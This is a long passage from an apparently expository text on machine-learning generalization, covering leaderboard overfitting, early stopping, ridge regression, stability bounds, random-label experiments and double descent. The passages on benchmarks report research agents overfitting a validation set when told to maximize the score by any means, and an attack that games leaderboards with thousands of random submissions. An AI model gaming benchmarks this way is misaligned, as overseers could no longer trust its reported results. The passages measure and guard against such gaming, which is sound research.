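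Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2019) looked for the same problem in more than a hundred contests on the website Kaggle. Contestants see a public leaderboard while they work, but a separate test set decides the final ranking. The researchers compared the public scores with the final ones and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

### Language-model benchmarks and research agents

Blum and Hardt's work suggests one reason for these results. Researchers who respond mainly to clear improvements over the previous best act on much the same feedback as the Ladder would give them. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, argue that this protection can fail for language models because their benchmarks report scores on several tasks. Only a new record changes the feedback when there is one overall score, but a model with several scores can be the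 best under one weighting of the tasks and mediocre under another, so many more submissions give researchers new information.

Allouah and Duchi prove that, for a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions k. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the test set must grow on the order of √k, as it must for answering arbitrary adaptive questions. They also attacked four real benchmarks with a version of the voting method, submitting random rules that sent each question to one of two language models. When the leaderboard showed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one dominated, the gap between scores on reused and fresh test questions at the 90th percentile averaged 8.4 points across the benchmarks. When it showed only new records in the overall score, the gap was 4.1 points. The attacker came first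 on the reused questions but not on the fresh ones in 95% of trials with the richer feedback and 49% with the single score. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions. It is still unknown how often ordinary development runs into the same problem.

AI systems that do machine-learning research can make hundreds of submissions quickly. Bertran and colleagues had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus use a validation set to improve models on eight tasks, from census data to language modelling. The scores on that set stayed close to the scores on another set that the agents never saw. To find out why, the researchers compressed each successful strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or word fragments) and gave it to a new agent that had the training data but no validation data. At 38 of 41 checkpoints, the new agent's model came within 5% of the original result or beat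 it. A prompt this short cannot contain much information about individual validation examples.

They also replaced the scores with a single bit indicating whether a submission was a new best. The agents did as well as before on all eight tasks. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible histories up to the last improvement. On 5,000 validation examples, that count gives a margin of 4.7 points, and the observed gaps were at most 1.9 points.

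The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. New agents working from short prompts reproduced none of those 38 results, but they reproduced 58 of the other 64. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) introduces REUSE, a procedure that applies similar limits to agents that modify themselves and test every version on the same benchmark. The agent learns only whether each change passed, and the tests divide the permitted error probability among all possible sequences of decisions.

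### Estimates from the training examples alone

Leave-one-out seems to require n training runs, but for some models a formula gives the same answer from one. If a is the average of n outcomes, the average without outcome y_i is (na − y_i)/(n − 1), and the error on the missing outcome is

$$y_i - \frac{na - y_i}{n-1} = \frac{y_i - a}{1 - 1/n}.$$

Every error grows by the same factor, so the buyer can divide the training risk of 0.24 by 0.9² to get 0.296 without refitting. Linear least squares has the same formula, with 1/n replaced by the example's *leverage*, which is how much its own prediction changes when its outcome changes by one unit.

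Neural networks have no such exact shortcut. Litman and Guo derive an approximation that uses a single training run. It adds a correction to R_S based on how much the loss on each example would rise if that example were given slightly less weight in training. For the ten mangoes, the correction is 0.053, which gives an estimate of 0.293.

They also apply the idea within a training step. For a batch of b examples with gradients g_1 to g_b, they treat each example in turn as a test set for an update computed from the others. A small step of size η against the average gradient of the others lowers the loss on example i by about η times the product of g_i with that average. Averaged over the batch, the improvement is

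$$\frac{\eta}{b(b-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} g_i \cdot g_j.$$

Progress measured on the batch itself would also include each gradient's product with itself, which is never negative, even for an example that is pure noise. Without those terms, the sum is an unbiased estimate of how fast the step lowers R_P, provided the batch is fresh. Suppose the buyer currently predicts 0.5 and takes batches of ten mangoes from the first market. The population risk falls at a rate of 0.16 per unit of step size, while progress measured on the batch averages 0.244.

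For a single parameter, the sum is positive when

$$\mu^2 > \frac{\sigma^2}{b-1},$$

where μ is the mean of its gradients in the batch and σ² their variance. Litman and Guo's rule updates the parameter only then. At a prediction of 0.5, a batch with four good mangoes has μ² = 0.04 and σ²/9 = 0.107, so the buyer ignores it and avoids a move away from 0.7. A batch with seven good mangoes passes, with 0.16 against 0.093. One with six good mangoes fails the test by the same margin as one with four, although it would have moved the prediction in the right direction.

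The practical version uses running averages and a gradual cutoff. It multiplies the step of Adam, a common variant of stochastic gradient descent, and stores one extra number per parameter. Litman and Guo tested it mainly on small problems with noisy data. They fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, after swapping the two answers in 30% of the pairs. Accuracy on clean pairs was 0.641, compared with 0.566 for ordinary training. A network learning to solve a physical equation from noisy starting values reached the target error in 2.4 times fewer steps than the best ordinary run, or 1.3 times fewer without a warm-up period. They also trained a network on division modulo 97, a task where networks often fit the training problems long before they can solve new ones. It reached 95% accuracy on held-out problems after 5,950 steps instead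 of 29,450. That network must go through its small training set many times, so the batches are not fresh and the proof of unbiasedness does not cover the result.

A step may not help even if the estimate of the slope is unbiased. In *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, Amir (2026) derives the largest useful step for squared loss in a linearized model. Gradient noise lowers that limit exactly when it affects predictions on the evaluation distribution. For the buyer at 0.5, the expected population risk falls only if the step size is below 0.66, whereas the limit with the exact gradient would be 1. Amir also proves that complete knowledge of the training dynamics does not determine how a model will perform on an arbitrary evaluation distribution. Estimates from the training run therefore apply to R_P but not to R_Q.

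Most training programs do not use a rule like Litman and Guo's, and on repeated data their gradient steps follow R_S alone. The surrounding pipeline can still estimate R_P from held-out examples. Developers use this estimate to choose the architecture, the learning rate and often when to stop training, so it helps determine which parameters are deployed even though it never enters a gradient.

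## Early stopping, from the 1990s

Deciding when to stop training is one of the simplest uses of held-out data. Training on a fixed sample usually keeps lowering R_S, while R_P often falls at first and then rises. *Early stopping* ends training before R_S reaches its minimum, when the loss on held-out examples suggests that R_P is lowest.

### The procedure

Developers measure the held-out loss at regular intervals, for instance after each pass through the training data, and save the parameters whenever the loss reaches a new low. A single check without improvement may be noise, so they end the run only after a set number of such checks in a row, called the *patience*, and then go back to the saved parameters. With a patience of five and the lowest loss at check 12, the run ends at check 17 and the developers keep the parameters from check 12.

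In *Early Stopping – But When?* (1998), Lutz Prechelt compared stopping rules of this kind in 1,296 training runs of small networks on 12 problems. The slower rules reduced error on new data by about 4% on average, but training took about four times as long.

The held-out examples don't affect the parameters the run passes through, so choosing among 100 checkpoints is like choosing among 100 models fixed in advance. With 10,000 held-out examples, picking the checkpoint with the highest held-out accuracy overstates its accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points on average. The actual overstatement is smaller because neighbouring checkpoints make nearly the same errors.

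### When the mango buyer should stop

Suppose the buyer starts from a guess of 0.5, and each step moves the prediction a tenth of the remaining distance towards the share of good mangoes in the notebook. This is gradient descent on the squared loss with a step size of 0.05. After t steps the prediction has covered a share s = 1 − 0.9^t of the distance. Averaged over all samples of ten mangoes from the first market, its excess risk is

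$$(1-s)^2 \times 0.04 + s^2 \times 0.021.$$

The 0.04 is the squared error of the starting guess, (0.5 − 0.7)², and the 0.021 is the variance of the share in a sample of ten, 0.7 × 0.3 / 10. As training goes on, the first term shrinks and the second grows.

| Steps | Average R_S | Average R_P |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.210 | 0.227 |
| 10 | 0.196 | 0.224 |
| 20 | 0.190 | 0.227 |
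| 50 | 0.189 | 0.231 |

R_S falls throughout, but R_P is lowest after ten steps, when the prediction has covered 65% of the distance. The generalization gap grows in proportion to s, from zero to 0.042.

The best time to stop depends on the starting guess and the sample. A buyer who starts from 0, which is much further from 0.7, should cover 96% of the distance. If four mangoes in ten are good, every step from 0.5 towards 0.4 raises R_P, so the buyer should not train at all. If seven in ten are good, the buyer should never stop. The buyer can't tell these two situations apart from the notebook, so the procedure needs held-out mangoes.

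### Strong directions first

When a model has more than one parameter, gradient descent also fits some parts of it much sooner than others. Suppose the buyer predicts quality from colour and softness. Most mangoes are either brown and soft or green and hard, so the inputs vary a lot along the direction of overall ripeness and little along the direction that separates soft green mangoes from hard brown ones. The *eigenvalue* λ of a direction measures how much the training inputs vary along it.

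For linear least squares, with half the mean squared error as the training loss, a step of size η multiplies the remaining distance to the best fit in each direction by 1 − ηλ. A model that starts from zero has therefore fitted, after t steps, the share

$$1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^t$$

of that direction. Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent*, give the general formula, which also covers other starting points and an added penalty. With η = 0.5 and eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, ten steps fit 99.9% of the strong direction and 4.9% of the weak one. It takes a thousand steps to fit 99.3% of the weak one.

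This order helps because noise matters most in the weak directions. If σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcomes, each direction that the model fits completely adds σ²/n to the expected excess risk, however small its eigenvalue. What the model gains by fitting the direction is λβ², where β is the true coefficient. With equal coefficients, the weak direction offers a hundredth of the gain at the same cost in noise. For a direction with fitted share s, the excess risk is

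$$(1-s)^2\lambda\beta^2 + s^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

if new inputs vary in the same way as the training inputs. The following table uses β = 1 in both directions and σ²/n = 0.05.

| Steps | Strong direction fitted | Weak direction fitted | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.010 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 4.9% | 0.059 |
| 100 | 100% | 39.4% | 0.061 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.3% | 0.099 |

If the true coefficient in the weak direction were 5, training longer would instead be better. The excess risk would be 0.276 after ten steps and 0.099 after a thousand. Early stopping therefore relies on the assumption that most of what can be learned lies in directions along which the inputs vary a lot.

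### Stopping early or adding a penalty

Statisticians had an older way to limit fitting in the weak directions. *Ridge regression* adds a penalty of ρ/2 times the sum of the squared coefficients to the training loss, then minimizes the total completely. It fits a share λ/(λ + ρ) of each direction. Ten gradient descent steps of size 0.5 correspond roughly to ρ = 1/(ηt) = 0.2. With that penalty, ridge regression fits 4.8% of the weak direction, almost the same as gradient descent, but only 83% of the strong direction, compared with 99.9% for gradient descent.

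The correspondence extends beyond least squares. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, prove a version for any smooth convex loss f, provided the steps are small enough. If gradient descent starts at θ₀ and c = 1/(ηT), the parameters after T steps satisfy

$$f(\theta_T) + \tfrac{c}{4}\|\theta_T - \theta_0\|^2 \;\le\; \min_z \left( f(z) + c\,\|z - \theta_0\|^2 \right).$$

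The run never computes a penalty for moving away from its starting point, but its final combination of fit and distance from that point is no worse than the best possible under a penalty four times as strong.

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani showed in 2019 that, in certain linear problems, the risk of gradient descent stopped at a suitable time is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression. Later papers seem to reach opposite conclusions about which method gives the lower population risk.

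Stark and Steinberger prove that early stopping cannot match the best ridge penalty except in trivial cases. They assume that the true coefficients are random and favour no direction, with a mean of zero and the same variance everywhere. Under that assumption, the best share to fit in each direction is λ/(λ + ρ*), where

$$\rho^* = \frac{\sigma^2 p}{\tau^2 n},$$

p is the number of coefficients and τ² is the expected sum of their squares. This has exactly the form of a ridge solution, so a single penalty is right for every direction at once. No single stopping time is, because 1 − (1 − ηλ)^t depends on λ in a different way. In the two-direction example ρ* is 0.05, which gives an excess risk of 0.056. Gradient descent with η = 0.5 does best after five steps, with 0.057. Stark and Steinberger also show that gradient descent with this penalty added improves with every step, so there is no reason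 to stop early. They give a method for estimating ρ* from the data.

In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) conclude that gradient descent "dominates" ridge regression, meaning that its excess risk is never more than a constant factor higher than ridge's, and on some families of problems is lower by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size. The result applies to each linear problem separately, rather than to an average over coefficients, provided the linear model is correct and the inputs meet some technical conditions.

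A small example shows how early stopping can have a large advantage over ridge regression. Suppose one strong direction has a true coefficient of 10, and a hundred weak directions, with eigenvalues of 0.01, contain only noise. A ridge penalty large enough to keep out the noise also shrinks the large coefficient, so even the best penalty leaves an excess risk of 0.39. In eight steps, gradient descent can fit 99.6% of the strong direction and less than 4% of each weak one, which gives an excess risk of 0.059.

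The two theorems are compatible because they use different standards. When the coefficients favour no direction, 0.057 against 0.056 is a loss for early stopping if the standard is the exact optimum, but a tie if constant factors are ignored. Stark and Steinberger make an assumption that excludes problems like the one with the large coefficient, and they acknowledge that their results fail when the true coefficients line up with the strongest direction. A user has reason to stop early if they expect the signal to lie mainly in the strong directions, and to tune a penalty if they expect it to be spread evenly.

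Wu and colleagues also compare gradient descent on the whole sample with a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, and find that neither is always better. They construct problems in which the single pass is better by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size, even when gradient descent is stopped at the best time. If the eigenvalues fall off quickly and without jumps, gradient descent is at least as good up to a constant factor.

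### How far one example can move the model

The calculations for least squares depend on its simple form. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016) give a more general argument for stochastic gradient descent, based on uniform stability. A learning procedure is *uniformly stable* to within ε if replacing one training example changes the expected loss on any example by at most ε. They show that the expected generalization gap is then at most ε, because a training example is statistically the same as a new one until training uses it. A low loss on that example is therefore misleading only to the extent that including it changed the model.

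To bound ε, they imagine two runs on samples that differ in one example. With n examples, a random step picks the differing example with probability 1/n. If the gradients are never larger than L, a step of size α_t can then push the two sets of parameters apart by at most 2α_tL. All other steps use the same example in both runs. For smooth convex losses and small enough steps, these cannot increase the distance. Adding up over T steps gives

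$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t.$$

With L = 1 and a constant step size of 0.01, each pass through the data adds 0.02 to the bound, so ten passes allow a gap of 0.2. More steps also generally bring R_S closer to its minimum. The expected excess risk is at most the sum of the remaining optimization error and ε, so the guarantee is best at some intermediate number of steps.

This is consistent with the examples from Vansover-Hager and colleagues, which show that a second pass can be ruinous, because the losses in those examples have sharp corners. On smooth convex losses, the gap after two passes with steps of 1/√n is at most 4L²/√n, which shrinks as the sample grows.

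For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, Hardt and colleagues need steps that shrink at least as fast as c/t. The bound is then of order

$$\frac{T^{\,1-1/(\beta c+1)}}{n},$$

where β limits how quickly the gradient can change. It grows more slowly than T because a run typically takes many steps before it meets the differing example, and by then the steps are small.

A bound that grows with the number of steps does not prove that the gap grows. For *strongly convex* losses, which curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount γ, the bound is 2L²/(γn) however long training lasts. The mango buyer's squared loss is strongly convex, and its bound for ten mangoes is 0.4, about ten times the actual average gap of 0.042.

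### Noisy labels and growing confidence

There is a further reason to stop training early when a classifier outputs probabilities. Suppose 90% of the mangoes of a certain colour are good. Under the *logarithmic loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the best prediction is 0.9, with an expected loss of 0.33. A prediction of 0.9999 has an expected loss of 0.92, and the expected loss grows without limit as the prediction approaches 1. All these predictions give the label "good", so the zero-one loss does not change.

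Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, show that training drives a model to this kind of overconfidence when it has at least as many parameters as examples. They assume that the inputs are Gaussian and that a logistic model with unknown true parameters generates the labels, with a constant amount of noise. With that many parameters, the model can match every training label, including the noisy ones. Multiplying the parameters that do so by ten makes the model more confident in all those labels and lowers R_S further, so gradient descent keeps increasing the parameters without limit. As they grow, R_S goes to zero and R_P under the logarithmic loss goes to infinity.

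With a suitable stopping time, the excess risk goes to zero as the sample grows, for every problem that meets the assumptions. In the simplest version of the theorem, training stops as soon as the model fits the sample as well as the true parameters would. Nobody knows the true parameters, so the guarantee is for the best stopping time, which a developer can only approximate with a held-out set.

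Early stopping can also make the predicted labels more accurate. For a broad class of these problems, Wu and colleagues prove that any linear classifier that fits every noisy label needs exponentially many examples to get close to the lowest possible error rate, while early-stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many. This does not hold for all problems, because fitting the noise is sometimes harmless.

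### Training past the lowest held-out loss

A stopping rule picks the best time to stop training for the loss it tracks, which for a language model is usually the log loss on the next token of held-out text. Developers often care more about something else, such as how much people like the answers, and several groups have found that this keeps improving after the held-out loss starts to rise.

An early case was InstructGPT, OpenAI's model for following instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers that contractors had written. The validation loss began to rise after one pass through the data, but they trained for 16 passes because human ratings kept improving, as did the scores from a *reward model*, a separate network trained to predict which answers people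 prefer. They chose the final version by its reward-model score on the validation prompts, so they were still selecting on held-out data from the same source, but with a different loss. The reward model can give a good answer a high score even if its wording differs from the contractor's, whereas the logarithmic loss penalizes the difference.

Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, took this much further. They trained language models for 20 passes on only 2,000 short text sequences, until the training loss was close to zero, then had them continue passages from Wikipedia, fiction and news. The models used *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable next token and tends to make ordinary models repeat themselves. Human judges compared each continuation with the original text. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, they rated 25.6% of the longer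 continuations at least as good as the original before this training, and 42.9% after it. The model's *perplexity*, the exponential of the average logarithmic loss, rose from 36 to 389 on the opening passages.

The effect looks smaller against a better baseline. The original model's continuations scored 38.5% when it sampled words at random from the more probable ones, which is closer to normal use. Copying does not explain the improvement, since the score barely changed when the researchers blocked the models from repeating stretches of the training text.

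One of their examples shows how both measures can move as they did. In a news passage, the next word after "Manchester" was "City". The original model gave "United" a probability of 42% and "City" 21%. Extra training raised the first to 93% and lowered the second to 2%. "United" was the most probable word both times, but the logarithmic loss on "City" rose from 1.6 to 3.9.

The training does more than raise the model's confidence. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, repeated it on a smaller model and compared the result with the original model after sharpening the original's probabilities to the same average confidence. Sharpening left the text as repetitive as before. This was almost certain to happen, because greedy decoding uses only the top-ranked token, which sharpening does not change. The retrained model, however, preferred a different token from the original in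 43% of steps, and the share of word pairs that were repetitions fell from 59% to 14%. On held-out text, the proportion of tokens for which the model's first choice was wrong stayed roughly stable while perplexity rose sharply. Under the zero-one loss, then, R_P hardly changed. Retraining improved the quality of whole passages, which next-token loss does not measure.

A similar pattern appears in models trained to reason. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models to imitate long worked solutions. They compared training once on many examples with training many times on a few, keeping the number of updates the same. With 51,200 updates, Olmo3-7B, an open model, averaged 17% on three mathematics and science benchmarks after one pass over 51,200 examples, and 39% after 32 passes over 1,600. Validation loss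 rose with the number of passes, but it measured how well the model predicted the wording of other worked solutions, while the benchmarks counted correct final answers to new questions. Repetition therefore lowered the deployment risk, taking the benchmark questions as Q and using the zero-one loss on final answers. Much of the difference came from how often models finished their answers within the length limit, which was 24% of the time after one pass and 89% after 32.

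Even on this measure, some models got worse with more repetition. The average for Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, peaked at 29% with eight passes and fell to 12% with 128. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping when the model predicts nearly every training token correctly. But with a fixed number of updates, more passes also mean fewer distinct examples, so the decline may be partly due to training on only 400 examples.

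Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reduced the training set to a single mathematics problem. The model writes many solutions to the problem, and training makes those with the right final answer more likely. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 36.0% to 73.6% on the benchmark MATH500, the same score as with 1,209 problems. It was solving its training problem almost every time before step 100, but with the best problem, its average on six benchmarks still rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. In another run, the model's solutions to the training problem eventually turned into multilingual gibberish around a correct calculation, while its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

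Here the researchers kept training after R_S stopped falling, but not past a minimum of held-out loss. A developer who tracked held-out accuracy would also have continued. The improvement was again in benchmark accuracy. Several of the reported scores come from the checkpoint that did best on those same benchmarks, so they are probably somewhat too high. Part of the gain came from learning to give answers in the expected format. A model trained only with an incentive to vary its output, and no reward for correct answers, reached 63.4% on MATH500.

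That suggests the model already had most of the ability. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mirage or Method?* by training two models on a single example, in subjects where they were strong and in subjects where they were weak. Qwen2.5-7B can often solve mathematics problems if it gets several attempts, and training on one example raised its MATH500 score from 40.8% to 65.2%, compared with 71.0% for the full training set. On a set of logic puzzles that it could rarely solve, one example left it at 0.8%, while the full set brought it to 42.6%.

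## 2016 to 2019: networks that fit random labels and still generalize

Early stopping is useful when a model that fits its whole training sample has also fitted the noise in it. By the mid-2010s, however, image networks often reached zero training error and still classified new images well. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested the usual explanations for this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by training the same networks on random labels.

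### True labels and random labels

Zhang and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 a label drawn at random from the ten classes. They kept each image's label fixed throughout training and left the architecture, learning rate and other settings unchanged. They did the same with the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

They also switched off the standard measures against overfitting, called *regularizers*. These were data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of the images; weight decay, which penalizes large parameters; and dropout, which disables random units during training. The table gives results for two versions of Inception, an image network. The small version, used for CIFAR-10, has 1.6 million parameters.

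| Data and labels | Regularizers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true | augmentation, weight decay | 100% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10, true | none | 100% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random | none | 100% | 9.8% |
| ImageNet, true | all three | 92.2% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet, true | augmentation | 92.3% | 73.0% |
| ImageNet, true | none | 99.5% | 59.8% |
| ImageNet, random | dropout, weight decay | 91.2% | 0.1% |
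| ImageNet, random | none | 95.2% | 0.1% |

After training on random labels, the networks necessarily did no better than chance on test images. Surprisingly, they could still fit the training labels, and this took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. They even fitted labels to images made of random pixels.

Regularizers improved performance, especially on ImageNet, but they don't account for most of it. The ImageNet network was still right 59.8% of the time without any regularizers, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Regularizers also didn't reliably prevent memorization, although AlexNet, an older design, failed to fit the random CIFAR-10 labels when trained with weight decay.

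### Why a small effective class is not the answer

The classical uniform convergence bounds are useless even when applied only to the models that gradient descent can reach, which may be a small part of the class a network can represent. If training could fit only one in a thousand of the possible labellings of the CIFAR-10 images, it would have failed on a random labelling with probability 99.9%. Training did fit random labels, so the reachable models must cover a large share of the 10^50,000 possible labellings. For a class with that many models, the finite-class formula gives a margin of error of 1.07, but an error rate cannot exceed 1.

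Zhang and colleagues make the same point with the *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of class size used in many later bounds:

$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{f\in F}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i f(x_i)\right].$$

Each σ_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the complexity is the average agreement between random labels and the model that fits them best. For models with outputs between −1 and 1, a class that can fit any labels has the maximum complexity of 1, so the bound does not limit the population risk.

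They also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any outcomes on n distinct inputs with d features. The construction projects the inputs onto a line at distinct points. It then places a hidden unit just before each point, with an output that is zero to the left of the unit's position and rises to the right. Working from left to right, one can set each unit's weight to fit the next point without changing the network's output at earlier points. For CIFAR-10, with colour images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, this takes about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

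Uniform stability, the alternative that Hardt and colleagues used for early stopping, has the same problem. Its ε has to cover every possible sample, including one with random labels, where the gap is 0.90, so ε is at least 0.90 and cannot explain a gap of only 0.14 on true labels. Katende (2026, *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*) argues that even a version of stability that tracks predictions during training fails for some linear models that fit noisy data exactly and still predict well.

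### Noisy labels keep the gap open

Suppose that even the best possible predictor is wrong with probability q, because the labels are partly random. A model that fits every training label, noise included, is said to *interpolate* the data. It has R_S = 0 and R_P ≥ q, so

$$R_P - R_S \ge q$$

for every sample size. The usual explanation of good performance, a low training risk plus a gap that shrinks as n grows, is therefore unavailable for this model.

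For example, suppose 15% of CIFAR-10 labels, in both the training set and new data, are replaced by a random wrong class. A model that misclassifies a fraction e of new images disagrees with 0.15 + 0.833e of their noisy labels. If it fits every training label and gets 10% of new images wrong, its generalization gap is 0.233. Training on a million more images could not bring the gap below 0.15, but it might reduce the excess risk from 0.083 to nearly zero.

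Some interpolating methods keep a positive excess risk too. Suppose the mango buyer predicts that each mango will be like the tried mango closest to it in colour, at a market where 70% are good and colour is irrelevant. Every mango already tried is closest to itself, so the training error is zero. The prediction for a new mango is wrong when it and its closest match differ in quality, which has probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Always answering "good" would be wrong only 30% of the time. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, give this method as the standard case of *tempered overfitting*, with an error of roughly twice the minimum when the noise is small.

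A bound on the gap can still be true for noisy data, but it has to be at least q. To show that an interpolating model is nearly optimal, the bound would have to be almost exactly q, and bounds with loose constants are far too imprecise for that. The argument depends on noise, so if the labels were perfectly predictable, a shrinking bound might still exist for the models that training produces.

### Uniform convergence can fail without noise

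Researchers looked for such bounds by restricting the class to networks with small parameters, or with parameters close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how two of these bounds changed with the amount of data. They trained five-layer networks one example at a time on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With ten times as much data, the test error fell to about 37% of its former value, while the bounds grew almost fivefold. The bounds scaled better with the amount of data when training used larger batches.

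Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether a better restriction on the class of models could give a useful bound. The smallest class that still works contains only the models that the training procedure produces on typical samples from the true distribution. They constructed a problem where every model in that class has a population risk near zero, yet uniform convergence still gives a bound close to 1.

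Each input in this problem has a few coordinates that determine the label and D coordinates of pure noise, where D is much larger than the number of training inputs, n. The labels are correct. One pass of gradient steps from zero produces a linear classifier that has learned the useful coordinates but has also added up the noise of all the training inputs. A positive score means a correct answer, and the useful coordinates contribute 4 to the score of every example. On a training example, the noise contributes about 32 more, because the classifier contains that same noise. On a new example the noise is unrelated, and with D = 1,000n it typically changes the score by about 1 in either direction, so the answer is almost always right.

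If the noise in every training input changes sign and the labels stay the same, the score becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed sample is as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. Uniform convergence therefore fails, because the classifier's error is 1 on a typical sample while its population risk is nearly 0. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small set of unlucky samples, but the set must be the same for every model, and each model has a different bad sample.

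Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a network trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. Yet when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network got all of them wrong. They conjecture that deep networks generally learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has small distortions around the training points.

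The result applies to bounds that limit the gap between training risk and population risk in both directions, as nearly all existing bounds do, and to training without explicit regularizers. It proves that uniform convergence fails in particular problems, but does not establish how often ordinary networks resemble these cases.

### Double descent

In the classical picture, population risk first falls and then rises as the class of models grows. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve past the *interpolation threshold*, where the model can first fit the training data exactly. They fitted 10,000 MNIST digits by least squares on N random features. While N was below 10,000, the test error fell and then rose, as in the classical picture. It peaked at N = 10,000, where the classifier was useless, and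 with more features it fell below its earlier minimum. They named this pattern *double descent*. A network with several outputs reaches the threshold when its number of parameters is roughly the number of examples times the number of classes. For 4,000 digits in ten classes, that is 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units.

A single training example is enough to explain the peak. Suppose the model is linear, the inputs are independent standard Gaussian values, and the outcome contains an error e. If we choose the exact fit with the smallest coefficients, as Belkin and colleagues did, the error shifts the coefficients by |e| divided by the length of the input vector. With one coefficient, the input is a single number that may be close to zero, so the shift can be very large. With a hundred coefficients, the length is about 10, so the shift is about a tenth of |e|.

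With n examples and noise variance σ², the noise adds on average

$$\sigma^2\frac{p}{n-p-1}\ \ (p<n-1), \qquad \sigma^2\frac{n}{p-n-1}\ \ (p>n+1)$$

to the excess risk. For n = 100 and σ² = 1 this gives:

| Coefficients p | 10 | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess risk from noise | 0.11 | 1.0 | 10 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

Past the threshold, the model also underestimates the true coefficients, which adds to the risk, so it can still predict poorly even when the error from noise falls a second time. How well it predicts depends on which exact fit the procedure chooses and whether that fit suits the problem.

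Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the same pattern in modern networks. They defined the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches almost zero training error. This depends on the network, the data and the length of training. They conjectured that increasing effective model complexity lowers test error when the complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples, and may raise test error when it is close to that number.

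"Deep Double Descent" (2019) first varied the width of ResNet-18, an image network. On CIFAR-10 with 15% noisy labels, the test error peaked at about the width where the network could just fit the training set. More noise, more data or data augmentation made the training set harder to fit and moved the peak to larger networks. Without added noise, the peak flattened into a plateau on CIFAR-10 but remained on the harder CIFAR-100.

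Longer training has a similar effect, because it lets the same network fit more examples. With noisy labels, the test error of large networks fell, rose as they came close to fitting the training set, and then fell again, sometimes below its first minimum. In medium-sized networks that could barely fit the data, test error only fell and then rose. A developer who stops training a large network at the first sustained rise in test error may therefore miss a better model later in the run.

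Adding data moves a procedure across the threshold in the opposite direction. Nakkiran and colleagues trained translation models on 4,000 and on 18,000 sentences, and at some model sizes the larger set gave worse results. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes this effect in linear models. In the example above, with p fixed at 100, increasing the number of examples from 50 to 90 raises the excess risk due to noise from 1.0 to 10.

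The conjecture does not precisely define "well below" or "well above", so it is hard to refute. The peak usually disappears when developers stop training at the best time, because the network then never fits the whole sample. Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception, on CIFAR-100. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that stopping at the best time may be why double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

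### Is the number of parameters the right measure?

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the peak to experiments by Vallet and colleagues in 1989, a theoretical analysis by Opper and colleagues in 1990, and a study by Duin in 2000 that found it in real data. Several of these early studies also found that some linear classifiers have no peak. The support vector machine, which looks for the widest margin between two classes, improved without one.

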